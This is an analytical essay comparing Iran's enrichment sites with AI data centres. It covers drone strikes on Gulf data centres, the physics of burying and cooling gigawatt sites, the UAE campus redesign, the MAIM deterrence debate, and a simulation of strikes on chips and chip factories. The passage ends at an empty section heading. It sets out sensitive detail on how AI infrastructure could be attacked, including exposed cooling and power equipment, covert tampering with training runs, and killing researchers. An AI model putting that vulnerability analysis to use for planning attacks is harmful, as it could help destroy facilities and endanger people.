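The Amazon sites provided general computing to banks, shops, governments and perhaps armed forces. Sites for training AI models are built differently, according to the Modern War Institute. A conventional data centre might draw around 20 megawatts, with 5 to 15 kilowatts for each rack of equipment. Large cloud sites draw more but are built on the same principles. An AI site packs specialised chips so densely that one rack can need over 100 kilowatts. A training cluster can contain more than 100,000 chips, which would need about 150 megawatts. (The institute's article prints 150,000 megawatts, evidently a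 slip for kilowatts.) Stargate UAE's first phase would draw more than six times as much.

The attacks show that a state with ordinary drones can cheaply put an unprotected building out of use. Joe Dominguez, head of the American power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion site in the Middle East that a $5,000 drone could take out (Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*). One drone would not destroy a site of that size, but even a hundred drones at ten times the price would cost $5 million, a four-thousandth of the site's value. By comparison, the attack on the hardened site at Fordow took twelve GBU-57 bombs and 15 years of study.

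AWS's fences, guards and cameras are meant to keep intruders out and do nothing against drones. Drones are cheap, but Iran's still had to get past the Gulf states' air defences, so an attack would not necessarily succeed.

The attacks have probably affected AI projects more by raising the perceived risk than by destroying equipment. Insurance for data centres has become much more expensive, and CNN reports that some insurers won't cover certain risks. Emirati officials are revising the design of the Abu Dhabi campus, according to Reuters' sources, although G42 says work is going ahead as planned. Those costs could slow construction in the Gulf or push it elsewhere.

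The attacks provide much less evidence about whether force can stop an AI project. Amazon's customers could keep working because the company had spare machines in dozens of other regions. A developer that lost a cluster of 100,000 specialised chips would have far fewer places to move its work, but nobody has yet attacked such a site.

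## Could an AI data centre be buried as Fordow was?

Engineers could put the computers of a large AI data centre as deep in a mountain as Fordow's centrifuges, but its power lines and probably most of its cooling equipment would have to stay at the surface. The largest AI site draws more than 2,000 times as much electricity as Fordow probably did, and nearly all of it becomes heat. An attacker who could not reach the chips could still stop them working by destroying the surface equipment. No known underground data centre comes close to the leading sites in size, though the United Arab Emirates is considering putting parts of its planned AI campus underground.

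### Size, power and cost

Iran planned a main hall at Fordow 250 metres long and 13 metres wide, or 3,250 square metres, according to the seized drawings that Albright and colleagues studied. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, put the power use of a typical centrifuge plant at about 160 watts per square metre, similar to that of a building where people prepare food. At that rate, the hall would need about 520 kilowatts. The published estimate of 200 kilowatts per 1,000 machines gives a similar figure, 540 kilowatts, for the 2,700 or so centrifuges that Iran had installed there by early 2014.

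The best public figures for AI sites come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates their power capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the New Carlisle, Indiana, site that Amazon runs for Anthropic as the largest. The site's computing hardware alone can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Cooling and other overheads add roughly a fifth, for a total of about 1,240 megawatts. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time, so the gap with Fordow is far larger than the likely error. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts of computing power in 2028.

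The difference in floor area is much smaller. At 100 kilowatts a rack, a gigawatt of computing hardware fills about 10,000 racks. Assuming each rack takes up 3 to 5 square metres, including its share of the aisles, they need 30,000 to 50,000 square metres, or 9 to 15 halls the size of Fordow's.

| | Enrichment plant | Largest AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 3,250 m² (Fordow's planned main hall) | Perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 m² for the racks alone |
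| Electrical load | About 0.5 MW | About 1,240 MW |
| Heat per square metre | 160 W | 20,000 to 33,000 W |
| Staff | A few dozen technicians to build a small plant | Probably hundreds to run it, thousands to build it |
| Cost | From about $20 million for one bomb's worth a year | About $46 billion |
| Building time | Fordow: over seven years without a centrifuge installed | 1 to 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt |
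| Visibility from space | Tunnels visible, purpose unclear for years | Cooling equipment shows the purpose and rough size |

The cost of the AI site comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives a range of $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, though it draws partly on Epoch AI's data. The building times also come from Epoch AI and include some projections.

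Fordow's low power use helped hide what it was for. Wood and colleagues write that infrared cameras cannot detect a load of 160 watts per square metre, whereas the older gaseous-diffusion plants needed 10,000. Western intelligence agencies knew of the site for years without agreeing on its purpose. One country noticed suspicious work there in satellite images in late 2007, and another added information that probably came from human sources. The allies became confident only in early 2009 that it was a centrifuge plant.

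An AI hall gives off two to three times as much heat per square metre as a gaseous-diffusion plant did. Epoch AI finds data centres by their chillers and cooling towers and can estimate a site's capacity from them. Burying the halls would not hide that equipment.

Smaller clusters are easier to conceal. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could secretly train a model under the sea on computing power equal to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They concluded that the state would more likely hide such a cluster underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building. The cluster would need about 150 megawatts and have a fourteenth of the computing power that Epoch AI expected the Colossus 2 data centre to have in 2026.

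### Getting the heat out

Air can carry the heat away, but only in enormous volumes. The flow needed equals the power divided by the density of air, its heat capacity and the rise in temperature. For one gigawatt and a 15-degree rise, that is

1,000,000,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1,005 × 15) ≈ 55,000 cubic metres a second.

At 10 metres a second, this air needs an intake of 5,500 square metres, a square 74 metres on each side, and an exhaust at least as large. Fordow's half a megawatt needs only about 29 cubic metres of air a second, which could pass through a shaft less than two metres wide. Iran's plans for Fordow's tunnels included blast traps to weaken the force of a bomb at the entrances. It is hard to see how engineers could protect openings three quarters the size of a football pitch in the same way.

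An underground site would therefore move its heat in water. Water that warms by 10 degrees carries a gigawatt at about 24 cubic metres a second, and two pipes a little over three metres wide, one out and one back, would be enough. Both would fit in a tunnel built for lorries. But the heat still has to go somewhere once it leaves the mountain. The usual way is to evaporate some of the water in cooling towers, and evaporating a kilogram absorbs about 2.4 million joules:

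1,000,000,000 ÷ 2,400,000 ≈ 417 kilograms a second, or 36,000 tonnes a day.

That is the daily water use of 240,000 people at 150 litres each. The cooling towers also need roughly a third as much air as direct air cooling, so putting them underground would still require huge openings. They would have to stand outside, where an ordinary bomb or a drone could hit them.

A coastal site could instead pump seawater through the mountain and return it to the sea about 10 degrees warmer. Its intake and outfall could be underwater, where they would be harder to hit than cooling towers. This is probably the best design for a buried site, but it still needs pumps and power, and the mountain must be beside cold, deep water.

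A buried data centre could not run for long without cooling. Suppose a one-gigawatt site had 100,000 square metres of halls, half for the racks and half for transformers, pumps and corridors, with ceilings eight metres high. If nothing else absorbed the heat, the air in the halls would warm by about one degree a second, and the machines would shut down almost at once. Engineers could store the heat in a tank of cold water, but it would take 690,000 tonnes of water, warmed by 30 degrees, to hold one day's heat, and the tank would be almost as large as the halls.

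Generating electricity inside the mountain is just as hard. A diesel generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours from a litre of fuel, so meeting Fordow's load would take some 3,000 litres a day, and one 30,000-litre tanker would last more than a week. A gigawatt site would need 6 million litres, or 200 tankers, a day. Its generators would also release about 1.5 times as much energy in heat as in electricity, much of it in exhaust gas that would need a separate vent.

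Natanz and Fordow also depended on outside supplies, and most of the damage there came through those connections. But a careful operator could have kept Fordow supplied from inside the mountain for some time, which would not be possible for a gigawatt data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier data centres are "so large and heat-emitting" that nobody can easily put them underground to escape conventional attack. They are right about the heat, but it prevents a builder from burying the cooling equipment, not the chips.

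Most of a data centre's value is in its chips, which normally survive a power cut, whereas spinning centrifuges often do not. An attack on the surface equipment of a buried data centre would therefore mainly shut it down until the owner replaced the cooling towers or transformers.

### Would burial take three to five times as long?

The best-known estimate of the time and money needed to bury an AI data centre comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It states that building deep underground can take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre, or several extra years, and would push total spending into the "several hundreds of billions" of dollars. The passage cites no source for either figure.

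This matters to their argument because a state that could shelter its AI project would have less to fear from sabotage. They suggest that rivals should formally agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

Iran's record seems to support the time estimate. The Amad planners scheduled Fordow to take two and a half years, from September 2001 to March 2004, but when inspectors first visited in October 2009, no centrifuges were in place. Pickaxe Mountain has taken about six years and does not appear to be operating. But Iran was digging under sanctions and, at Fordow, in secret. Albright and colleagues think the invasion of Iraq and the inspections that began in 2003 disrupted Fordow's schedule, and satellite images show little progress there between June 2004 and March 2005. A rich government building openly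 would probably be much faster.

The digging itself need not take long. The 100,000 square metres of halls assumed above would require removing about 800,000 cubic metres of rock. A crew that advances a hall 13 metres wide and eight metres high by four metres a day removes about 400 cubic metres, so ten crews could finish in 200 working days, plus time for digging access tunnels, lining the halls and dealing with any bad rock.

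*Computing at Sea* (2026) gives 18 to 36 months as the usual construction time for a large data centre, and reports waits of more than five years for a grid connection in several major markets. A developer could dig during that wait. Burial might add one to three years in good conditions, less than the threefold to fivefold increase Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, but these figures are rough.

The cost estimate is weaker. Even at an assumed $1,000 a cubic metre, which should cover excavation and lining, the halls would cost $0.8 billion, or about 2 percent of the price of a gigawatt site. Longer pipes, stronger pumps, fire protection and spare equipment would add to that. If burial doubled the cost of everything except the computing hardware, the price of the site would rise from $44 billion to $58 billion, and if it multiplied that cost by five, the price would reach $100 billion.

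For a site as large as Fairwater, the same fivefold increase gives about $230 billion. "Several hundreds of billions" therefore requires both a very large site and pessimistic assumptions. A five-gigawatt project would cost about $220 billion even without burial, so the quoted figure may mostly reflect the size of the project Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind.

They make a stronger point about expansion, arguing that enlarging a buried supercomputer to hold ten times as many chips would be prohibitively difficult. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means a tenfold increase in about 23 months. A buried hall designed to match today's largest site could therefore have far less capacity than the largest site when it opened.

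Better chips account for part of that growth, and an operator can install them in an existing hall, as Iran did with better centrifuges at Fordow. Electrical load is growing more slowly: the largest site planned for 2028 would draw about twice as much power as today's largest. Still, doubling the load of a finished mountain site means cutting new tunnels for pipes and cables, whereas in open country an operator can add another building.

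Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a rival could sabotage the project during its long construction. Israel, for example, bombed Iraq's and Syria's reactors before either had started up. But the United States and Israel left Pickaxe Mountain alone in two wars, even though they controlled the sky above it.

### Data centres already in mines and bunkers

Companies have put computers underground for decades, and *Underground AI Data Centers* (Kadia, 2025) reports that demand for AI is reviving the idea. Existing underground sites are much smaller than the leading AI sites. Pionen, a former civil-defence bunker under about 30 metres of granite in Stockholm, has around 1,200 square metres of floor and about 1.5 megawatts of cooling. It is smaller than Fordow's hall but has three times the power.

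The Chinese company Tencent has built a data centre in a hillside in Guizhou province, with about 30,000 square metres of tunnels, according to press reports.

Lefdal, a data centre in a former mine on Norway's west coast, is a better test. Its operator advertises about 120,000 square metres of floor and room for some 200 megawatts, cooled with water from the neighbouring fjord, though the 200 megawatts is potential capacity rather than current use. That is more floor than the estimate above allows for a gigawatt, with only a fifth of the power, so space evidently does not limit the size of a data centre in an existing mine.

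Lefdal shows that a 100,000-chip cluster could probably run inside a mountain today. It provides little evidence about the cost of burying a gigawatt data centre, because miners had already dug the halls and the site was next to a fjord. Its builders also did not design it to withstand air attack, so it does not show how long its cooling would last under bombardment.

Armed forces want much smaller installations. ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026), a Russian report, describes two companies' plan to bury small AI computing units for the American military using a lorry-mounted drilling rig. A unit that small is more like a centrifuge plant than a frontier data centre, because its heat is manageable and its owner can build several.

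### How the Emirates are redesigning their campus

The United Arab Emirates is the first country known to have reconsidered a very large AI site because of air attack. The plan was for a single five-gigawatt campus covering 10 square miles (26 square kilometres) in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the project in May 2025 and called it the largest of its kind outside the United States.

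Reuters reported on 11 September 2026, in the article carried by The Straits Times, that after Iran's attacks the Emirates was likely to replace the campus with a network of data centres around the country. It cited six anonymous people familiar with the matter, including an American official and a Western diplomat. The first phase, the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster, was expected to go ahead at its original site with some protection against air attack.

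Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan or how it would affect costs and timing. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) contains no independent confirmation, and in late October EconoTimes was still describing a five-gigawatt campus. The Reuters report is credible, given the number and variety of its sources, but the measures it describes are options under discussion.

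**Spreading the sites out** would force an attacker to use more weapons. It did not protect Iran's two enrichment plants, which were about 150 kilometres apart, because Israel and the United States had enough aircraft and bombs for both. It should help more in the Gulf, where Iran has to get its drones and missiles past Emirati defences. But every part of the Emirates is within range of Iranian missiles, and each site would still be large and visible.

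Dispersal is also a bigger disadvantage for a data centre than for an enrichment programme. Iran Watch points out that Iran could split its centrifuges between two small plants, so that one could keep running if an attacker bombed the other. Two half-sized plants do the same total work as one large plant. A training run works best when all its chips are on one fast network, although some developers already link distant sites. Running finished models for customers is much easier to divide.

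Building underground would protect the chips well against the drones that hit Amazon's sites. Eight metres of cover at Natanz forced Israel to use penetrating bombs, and Iran is not known to have anything like the GBU-57. Shallow burial might therefore be enough, and it would cost much less than building inside a mountain. Ballistic missiles are a harder problem, since they arrive much faster and carry far more explosive than drones. The cooling towers would remain exposed at either depth. If evaporation cooled all five gigawatts, the sites would need about 180,000 tonnes of water a day, in a country that gets most of its drinking water from desalination plants on the coast.

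Officials are also considering putting the facilities that hold the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The Emirates is mostly flat desert, but has mountains in the north and north-east, in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. This option most resembles Fordow, because a military data store can be small enough to keep its generators and fuel in the rock. Both emirates have coasts, so seawater cooling is possible, though Ras Al Khaimah is nearer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is.

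Blast-resistant concrete works against near misses and small warheads. It failed at Fordow, where American planners assigned one bomb to break the concrete cap on each ventilation shaft. An attacker with only drones has no comparable bomb. Transformers and cooling towers, however, need open air around them, so concrete walls can shield them from the side but not from above.

**Air defence** would include electronic jamming equipment and interceptors for drones and missiles. Iran's defences collapsed in June 2025 after Israel had spent more than a year wearing them down, and Iran probably could not do that to the Emirates' defences. Even effective defences can let a drone or missile through, as seems to have happened at Al Udeid in Qatar, and one hit on a substation could stop a data centre for weeks. Interceptors would be most useful combined with spare equipment, so that an occasional hit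 did not shut the site.

**Backup power and cooling** address the weakness that the attackers exploited at Natanz, but the spare equipment has to stand well away from the original. Natanz had backups, and Israel destroyed them on the first day along with the main supply. Iran seems to have drawn the same lesson, as it scattered its cooling units around the site afterwards. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* puts cooling systems at $5 billion to $10 billion a gigawatt, so a complete second set of them for all five gigawatts would cost $25 billion to $50 billion, about as much as another gigawatt data centre.

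## Would destroying AI facilities set a rival back for long?

Destroying AI facilities would probably set a rival back for a few years at most. In a 2026 simulation of strikes on American and Chinese AI chips, the likely delay was roughly one to five years. For an attack in the last year before a country built superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every cognitive task), the delay never exceeded three years. To hold a rival back for longer, an attacker would have to keep striking as the rival rebuilt. Iran's experience supports that conclusion, but it fits less well with the simulation's assumption that the victim keeps building at full speed, because Iran left its bombed plants in ruins.

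### What MAIM proposes

The length of the delay matters most for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the training-data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even escape nuclear deterrence. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger. In their view, rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait for the result. They think the great powers are already in this position and that governments should make it more orderly.

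Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of steps. A state first spies on its rival's project. It may then use insiders or hackers to tamper with training, so that the finished model performs badly and the developer does not know why. If that is not enough, it can openly attack the computers that control a data centre's cooling or a nearby power station. Physical attacks on data centres come later, though the group thinks they are probably unnecessary. The last resort is to threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

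Covert sabotage of AI development has been compared to Stuxnet, which probably delayed Iran's enrichment at Natanz by some months. That meant little to a programme that had lasted decades, but the same delay could matter much more in a close AI race. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a few months of bad training runs could erase most of the American lead.

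Stuxnet is a poor model for a deterrent because its makers wanted Iranian engineers to blame their own machines, and an attack cannot deter a government that does not know it happened. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in their September 2025 reply to critics that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack. That is reasonable, since the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whoever the saboteur is, but the victim must still realise that it was sabotaged.

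In the same reply, Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts" to distinguish it from Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear balance it is named after. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM would act before its rival finished its AI project.

Iran is an awkward example for a theory of deterrence. Years of threats did not stop it from enriching uranium, and Iran says those threats were why it set up Fordow. The threats may have helped dissuade Iran from building a bomb, but nobody can test that.

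### Could a rival tell when to act?

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney, who wrote their critique as researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that AI has no equivalent signal. If the United States moved towards superintelligence in small steps, China would have no obvious moment to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that at least one red line is usable, which they call an intelligence recursion. In it, AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their own successors. They also argue that a threat doesn't have to be precise. American generals have said that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. This example shows that a vague threat can deter a large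 and obvious act, but it is weaker evidence about gradual acts, which worried Wildeford and Delaney.

David Abecassis, another critic, argued that a recursion could finish within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) defines a lagging state's time to respond as the time it would need to catch up, minus the delay in carrying out a response, and finds that this time gets shorter as compute grows. A threat that is workable today may therefore not be workable in a few years.

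Jason Ross Arnold makes the fullest case that rivals could not see enough, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He gives four reasons:

- Chips, compute and data centres are imperfect measures of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost far less than its American equivalents.
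- A breakthrough may come too quickly for spies to report it.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, do the work.
- Spying can itself cause a crisis, since an agent who is monitoring a project looks much like one who is stealing from it.

Arnold imagines American analysts seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistaking it for a race to superintelligence. They might also miss a new model design that put China ahead.

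Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say the danger comes from the AI race, not from MAIM. They are right that it would exist without MAIM, but under MAIM governments would sabotage or bomb facilities based on their intelligence, which makes each mistake more harmful. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states develop ways to check on one another, such as verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. Arnold objects that some of these tools do not exist yet and might arrive too late.

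Observation may be easier than Arnold fears, at least for China. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the arguments on both sides, Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American projects closely because the companies' security is weak. He also thinks automated research would take off slowly enough for China to notice. But he says it is much harder to forecast what an unprecedented technology will do than to find out what a company is building.

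Nuclear programmes are easier to judge than AI programmes. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, though some senior American officials still did not believe the evidence. Inspectors could measure how far Iran had enriched its uranium and knew how much enrichment a bomb required. No one knows how much compute superintelligence requires, or whether more compute would be enough.

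### Would the threat deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, argued in 2025 that the threat of sabotage gives a rival little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their main point, that a state that halts its programme to avoid sabotage loses the programme anyway, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid an attack.

Defenders of MAIM reply that it can be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would leave less for research. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push it towards safer ones. And if it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. This claim is more modest than the original promise that no state would dare to bid for dominance, and easier to defend, but it still depends on attacks causing a long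 enough delay to matter.

The objection also leaves out the losses from escalation. An attack can escalate into a war in which the victim loses far more than its programme. Iran lost its supreme leader and its most senior commanders as well as its centrifuges. Such a war would also do serious harm to the attacker, especially if the victim had nuclear weapons.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit "hundreds of AI-related targets" in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also points out that a state which reached superintelligence first might be able to block the attack, which would reward it for racing faster. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many steps, so no single moment would justify a war.

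Instead of MAIM, he suggests that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and prepare to withstand an attack if the promise fails. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues for making AI projects resilient enough to survive an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want data centres to remain vulnerable.

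Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. That makes the chance of all three about 25 percent. The estimates are personal judgements, but stating them separately helps readers see where they might disagree. The second depends heavily on whether attacks can cause such a delay at all.

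The critics are most united in doubting that destroying AI facilities would set a rival back for long. Wildeford and Delaney note that a country can rebuild data centres and move training elsewhere. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, also questions whether sabotage can deny a rival progress. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that chip supply chains are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Both positions can be right if data centres are easy to replace and chip factories are not, which is roughly what the 2026 simulation found.

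### Simulating the loss of the chips

The simulation starts from the amount of "effective compute" a country would need to reach a given level of AI. Effective compute is the number of calculations that chips perform, adjusted for better software, so a method that halves the calculations needed for a task doubles effective compute. The targets are for two milestones, first an AI better than human experts at AI research and then superintelligence.

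The simulation starts with a yearly forecast of world chip supply and uses data from Epoch AI to divide the chips between countries and sites. China's share is about 14 percent, falling to 9 percent by the time of the attack as the United States cuts off imports, smuggling and remote access. A separate model estimates how quickly software improves with a given amount of compute. The simulation then removes some of the chips and measures how much later each country reaches its target.

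| Attack | What it destroys | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres only | 50 to 90 percent of existing compute | Little delay |
| Chip supply only | The main chip and chip-packaging factories | Longest delay nearly ten times as great, but weak close to superintelligence |
| Both at once | Existing compute and the factories | Similar longest delay, but the effect lasts |
| Both, with repeated strikes | Also 90 percent of the new compute installed each month | Much the longest delay |

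Destroying a country's chips but not the factories that supply them achieves little. Suppose the country's compute is 1 just before the attack and would otherwise double every year, reaching 2^t after t years. If the attacker destroys 90 percent of the chips but new ones keep arriving as planned, the country has 2^t − 0.9. If the attacker instead cuts chip deliveries by 90 percent, the country has 0.9 + 0.1 × 2^t. If the attacker does both, the country has 0.1 × 2^t. The table shows how many months each attack puts the country behind its original course.

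| Time since the attack | 90% of chips destroyed | 90% of deliveries stopped | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 months | 10 months | 40 months |
| 2 years | 4 months | 19 months | 40 months |
| 3 years | 2 months | 27 months | 40 months |

Destroying data centres causes a large loss of compute, but the loss fades quickly because each year's new chips outnumber all the old ones. The loss from stopping chip deliveries grows over time. Doing both leaves the country with a tenth of the compute it would have had, which keeps it 40 months behind.

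This arithmetic leaves out software progress, which is the main reason a real delay could be shorter. If better methods also doubled every year what each chip could do, effective compute would grow fourfold a year, and a country would make up a tenfold loss in about 20 months instead of 40. An attack would also slow software progress, since researchers need chips for their experiments. In the simulation, which accounts for this, software still improves too quickly for an attacker to hold a country back indefinitely.

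The victim can also change how it uses its remaining chips. In the simulation, the government can take nine tenths of the surviving compute and give it to the leading developer for research. This nearly cancels the effect of attacking both data centres and factories.

Suppose the leading company has 15 percent of the country's compute and uses 37 percent of that to serve customers, the share assumed in the simulation. That leaves about 9.5 percent of the national total for research. An attack then destroys 90 percent of the country's compute. If nine tenths of what remains goes to research, that is 9 percent of the original total, nearly as much as the company had for research before.

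If the attacker had hit only the factories, the company would get nine tenths of an intact stock and have far more compute than before the attack. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could therefore speed up the leading American project for a while.

Pooling the surviving chips would be harder in practice. They would be of different types and in many places, and a large training run works best on one fast network. They would be more useful for experiments, which engineers can run separately. The rest of the economy would also lose its AI services.

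### What the results depend on

The simulation's most important assumption is that the victim's investment does not fall after an attack. Its author expects private investors and insurers to be reluctant to pay for new facilities that might also be attacked. Governments might pay instead. Iran's strikes in the Gulf made data centres much more expensive to insure, which suggests that investors and insurers would indeed be reluctant. But neither Amazon nor the American government saw the Gulf sites as part of a race for survival.

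The simulation also measures attacks by the share of compute they destroy, without assessing whether an air force could destroy that much. Its author estimates that an attacker would need to hit several dozen sites, including chip factories, and that each might have several halls or power connections to destroy separately. Mazarr's figure of hundreds may come from counting more of the supporting infrastructure, or from counting buildings instead of sites.

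Numbers like these are within reach of a strong air force, as Israel's opening wave in June 2025 showed. But Israel had already worn down Iran's air defences, and neither the United States nor China could expect the other's to be so weak. China would have the harder task, because most of the compute is American and Chinese forces are less able to strike at long range. Destroying chip factories in Taiwan would also cut off many of the chips China imports or smuggles.

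Attacks on chip factories work best early, before most of the chips a rival will need have been made. But at that stage, there is little evidence that the rival's project is dangerous enough to justify a war. By the time the evidence is clear, most of the chips are already installed.

The simulation covers only the destruction of chips and factories, not sabotage of training runs, economic sanctions or nuclear attacks. Delaney notes that nuclear explosions high above the United States could damage power grids and electronics over a very wide area, which he thinks would set AI back by years. Such an attack would harm far more than AI, and a threat to carry one out to delay AI by a few years would be hard to believe.

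### Uranium and weights

The 2025 strikes on Iran destroyed enrichment equipment, but the 60 percent uranium that equipment had made probably survived. A hundred or so centrifuges could finish enriching it for a bomb.

Trained model weights also store work already done, and they are easier to preserve. A copy can be in another country within hours, and an attacker can't be sure of destroying every copy. Developers also save the partly trained model at intervals during a run, so destroying a cluster loses only the work done since the last save. If an attack came on day 80 of a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, the remaining ten days of work would take about 100 days on 10,000 similar chips, provided the smaller cluster could handle the model.

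The comparison between model weights and Iran's enriched uranium fails if the attacker wants to stop a model that the rival has not started to train. Iran's uranium was nearly finished material for a known kind of weapon. The weights of today's best model may represent only a small part of the work needed for superintelligence, and developers often train a new model largely from scratch. A developer also needs many chips to use its weights. An attack that left a developer with its weights but very few chips would set it back for longer than an attack that left Iran with its uranium and a hundred centrifuges.

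A rival could also steal a copy of the leader's model weights, which would help it catch up without slowing the leader. Iran's enemies had no such option, since seizing Iran's uranium would have left Iran without it. A commenter defending MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article counts theft as sabotage because it helps the thief catch up. Wildeford and Delaney see the possibility of theft as a reason to doubt that any country would get far enough ahead to be worth attacking.

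### Centrifuges and chips

Iran recovered from Stuxnet and the 2021 blackout because it made its own centrifuges and kept spares. Few AI developers could do the same with chips. The simulation's author counts fewer than ten leading factories that make or package advanced chips, and destroying them would stop more than 90 percent of new supply for years. Israel attacked Iran's centrifuge workshops in June 2025 for a similar reason, to make lost centrifuges harder to replace.

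Losing installed equipment matters less in AI than in enrichment because compute is growing so quickly. Iran took about four years from late 2009 to nearly double the number of centrifuges in its underground plant at Natanz. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the leading AI sites has been doubling in less than a year, so a destroyed cluster would be small compared with those built two years later. Replacement chips would also be faster than the ones destroyed.

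Data centres also have an advantage over enrichment sites because chips normally survive the kind of power cut that ruins centrifuges. To cause the large losses in the simulation, an attacker would have to destroy the data halls or strike again whenever the owner repaired the site.

A temporary setback matters more in a race. Iran was not competing with another country to enrich uranium first, so a year's delay did not by itself do it any permanent harm. But if two AI projects were only a few months apart, delaying one by a year could decide the outcome. An attacker that was behind might need only enough time to overtake. However, the victim could strike back at the attacker's data centres, and then neither might gain much.

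### People and hidden sites

Israel killed at least ten Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, and the effect on the programme is still uncertain. Delaney lists frequent assassinations of leading researchers among the things China might do to slow American AI, and ranks them as more severe than sabotage but less severe than missile strikes. AI expertise is spread across many competing companies and universities, and much of it is in published papers, so killing a few people would probably slow the field even less than it slowed Iran's programme. It could do more harm to a single company with secret methods. In the simulation, surviving staff are free to work, as they were in Iran, where knowledge survived the destruction of buildings.

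If AI systems came to do most of the research, part of the expertise would be in their weights. A government could preserve that part by keeping a copy of the weights, although it would still need chips to run them.

The biggest difference from Iran's case is that AI facilities are harder to hide. Iran could hide a small enrichment plant in a large room, but a leading AI data centre is far larger and hotter. This is partly why Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are exposed to attack. Wildeford and Delaney answer that developers may learn to train models across many smaller sites, or conceal data centres underground.

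*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that MAIM, a balance based on threats of sabotage, is stable only while states can see each other's projects and easily disrupt them. Both conditions probably hold while leading models need many thousands of chips in one place. If developers could spread the work over hundreds of ordinary-looking buildings, an attacker would face a problem much more like finding a small enrichment plant.

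### The need to come back

In the simulation, only repeated strikes cause a delay that keeps growing. If an attacker destroyed the chip factories and 90 percent of the existing compute, and then 90 percent of every new delivery, the victim would have about 2 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had after three years, based on the arithmetic above.

Iran's experience supports this part of the simulation. Iran rebuilt after each attack before 2025, but no one has detected any enrichment there since June 2025, while the threat of further strikes has continued. One bombing raid probably would not have had that effect if Iran had believed it could repair its enrichment halls without being attacked again.

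The same record suggests that the simulation may underestimate how long an attack would delay a rival. Iran dug at Pickaxe Mountain instead of repairing its known enrichment halls. If a large country also moved its AI work somewhere safer before resuming it, the move would add to the delay. But Iran was much weaker than its attackers, and a country that believed it could win a race might accept the losses and keep building in the open.

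The delay caused by an attack might also be of little use. The simulation's author expects a victim to move its projects into protected sites under military control and to work on ways of defeating the attacker. Researchers hoping to use the delay to make AI safer would then know less about the most dangerous project. Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed sites has similarly reduced what outsiders know about its nuclear program.

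## Do the Iran strikes make an attack on AI facilities more likely or easier to justify?

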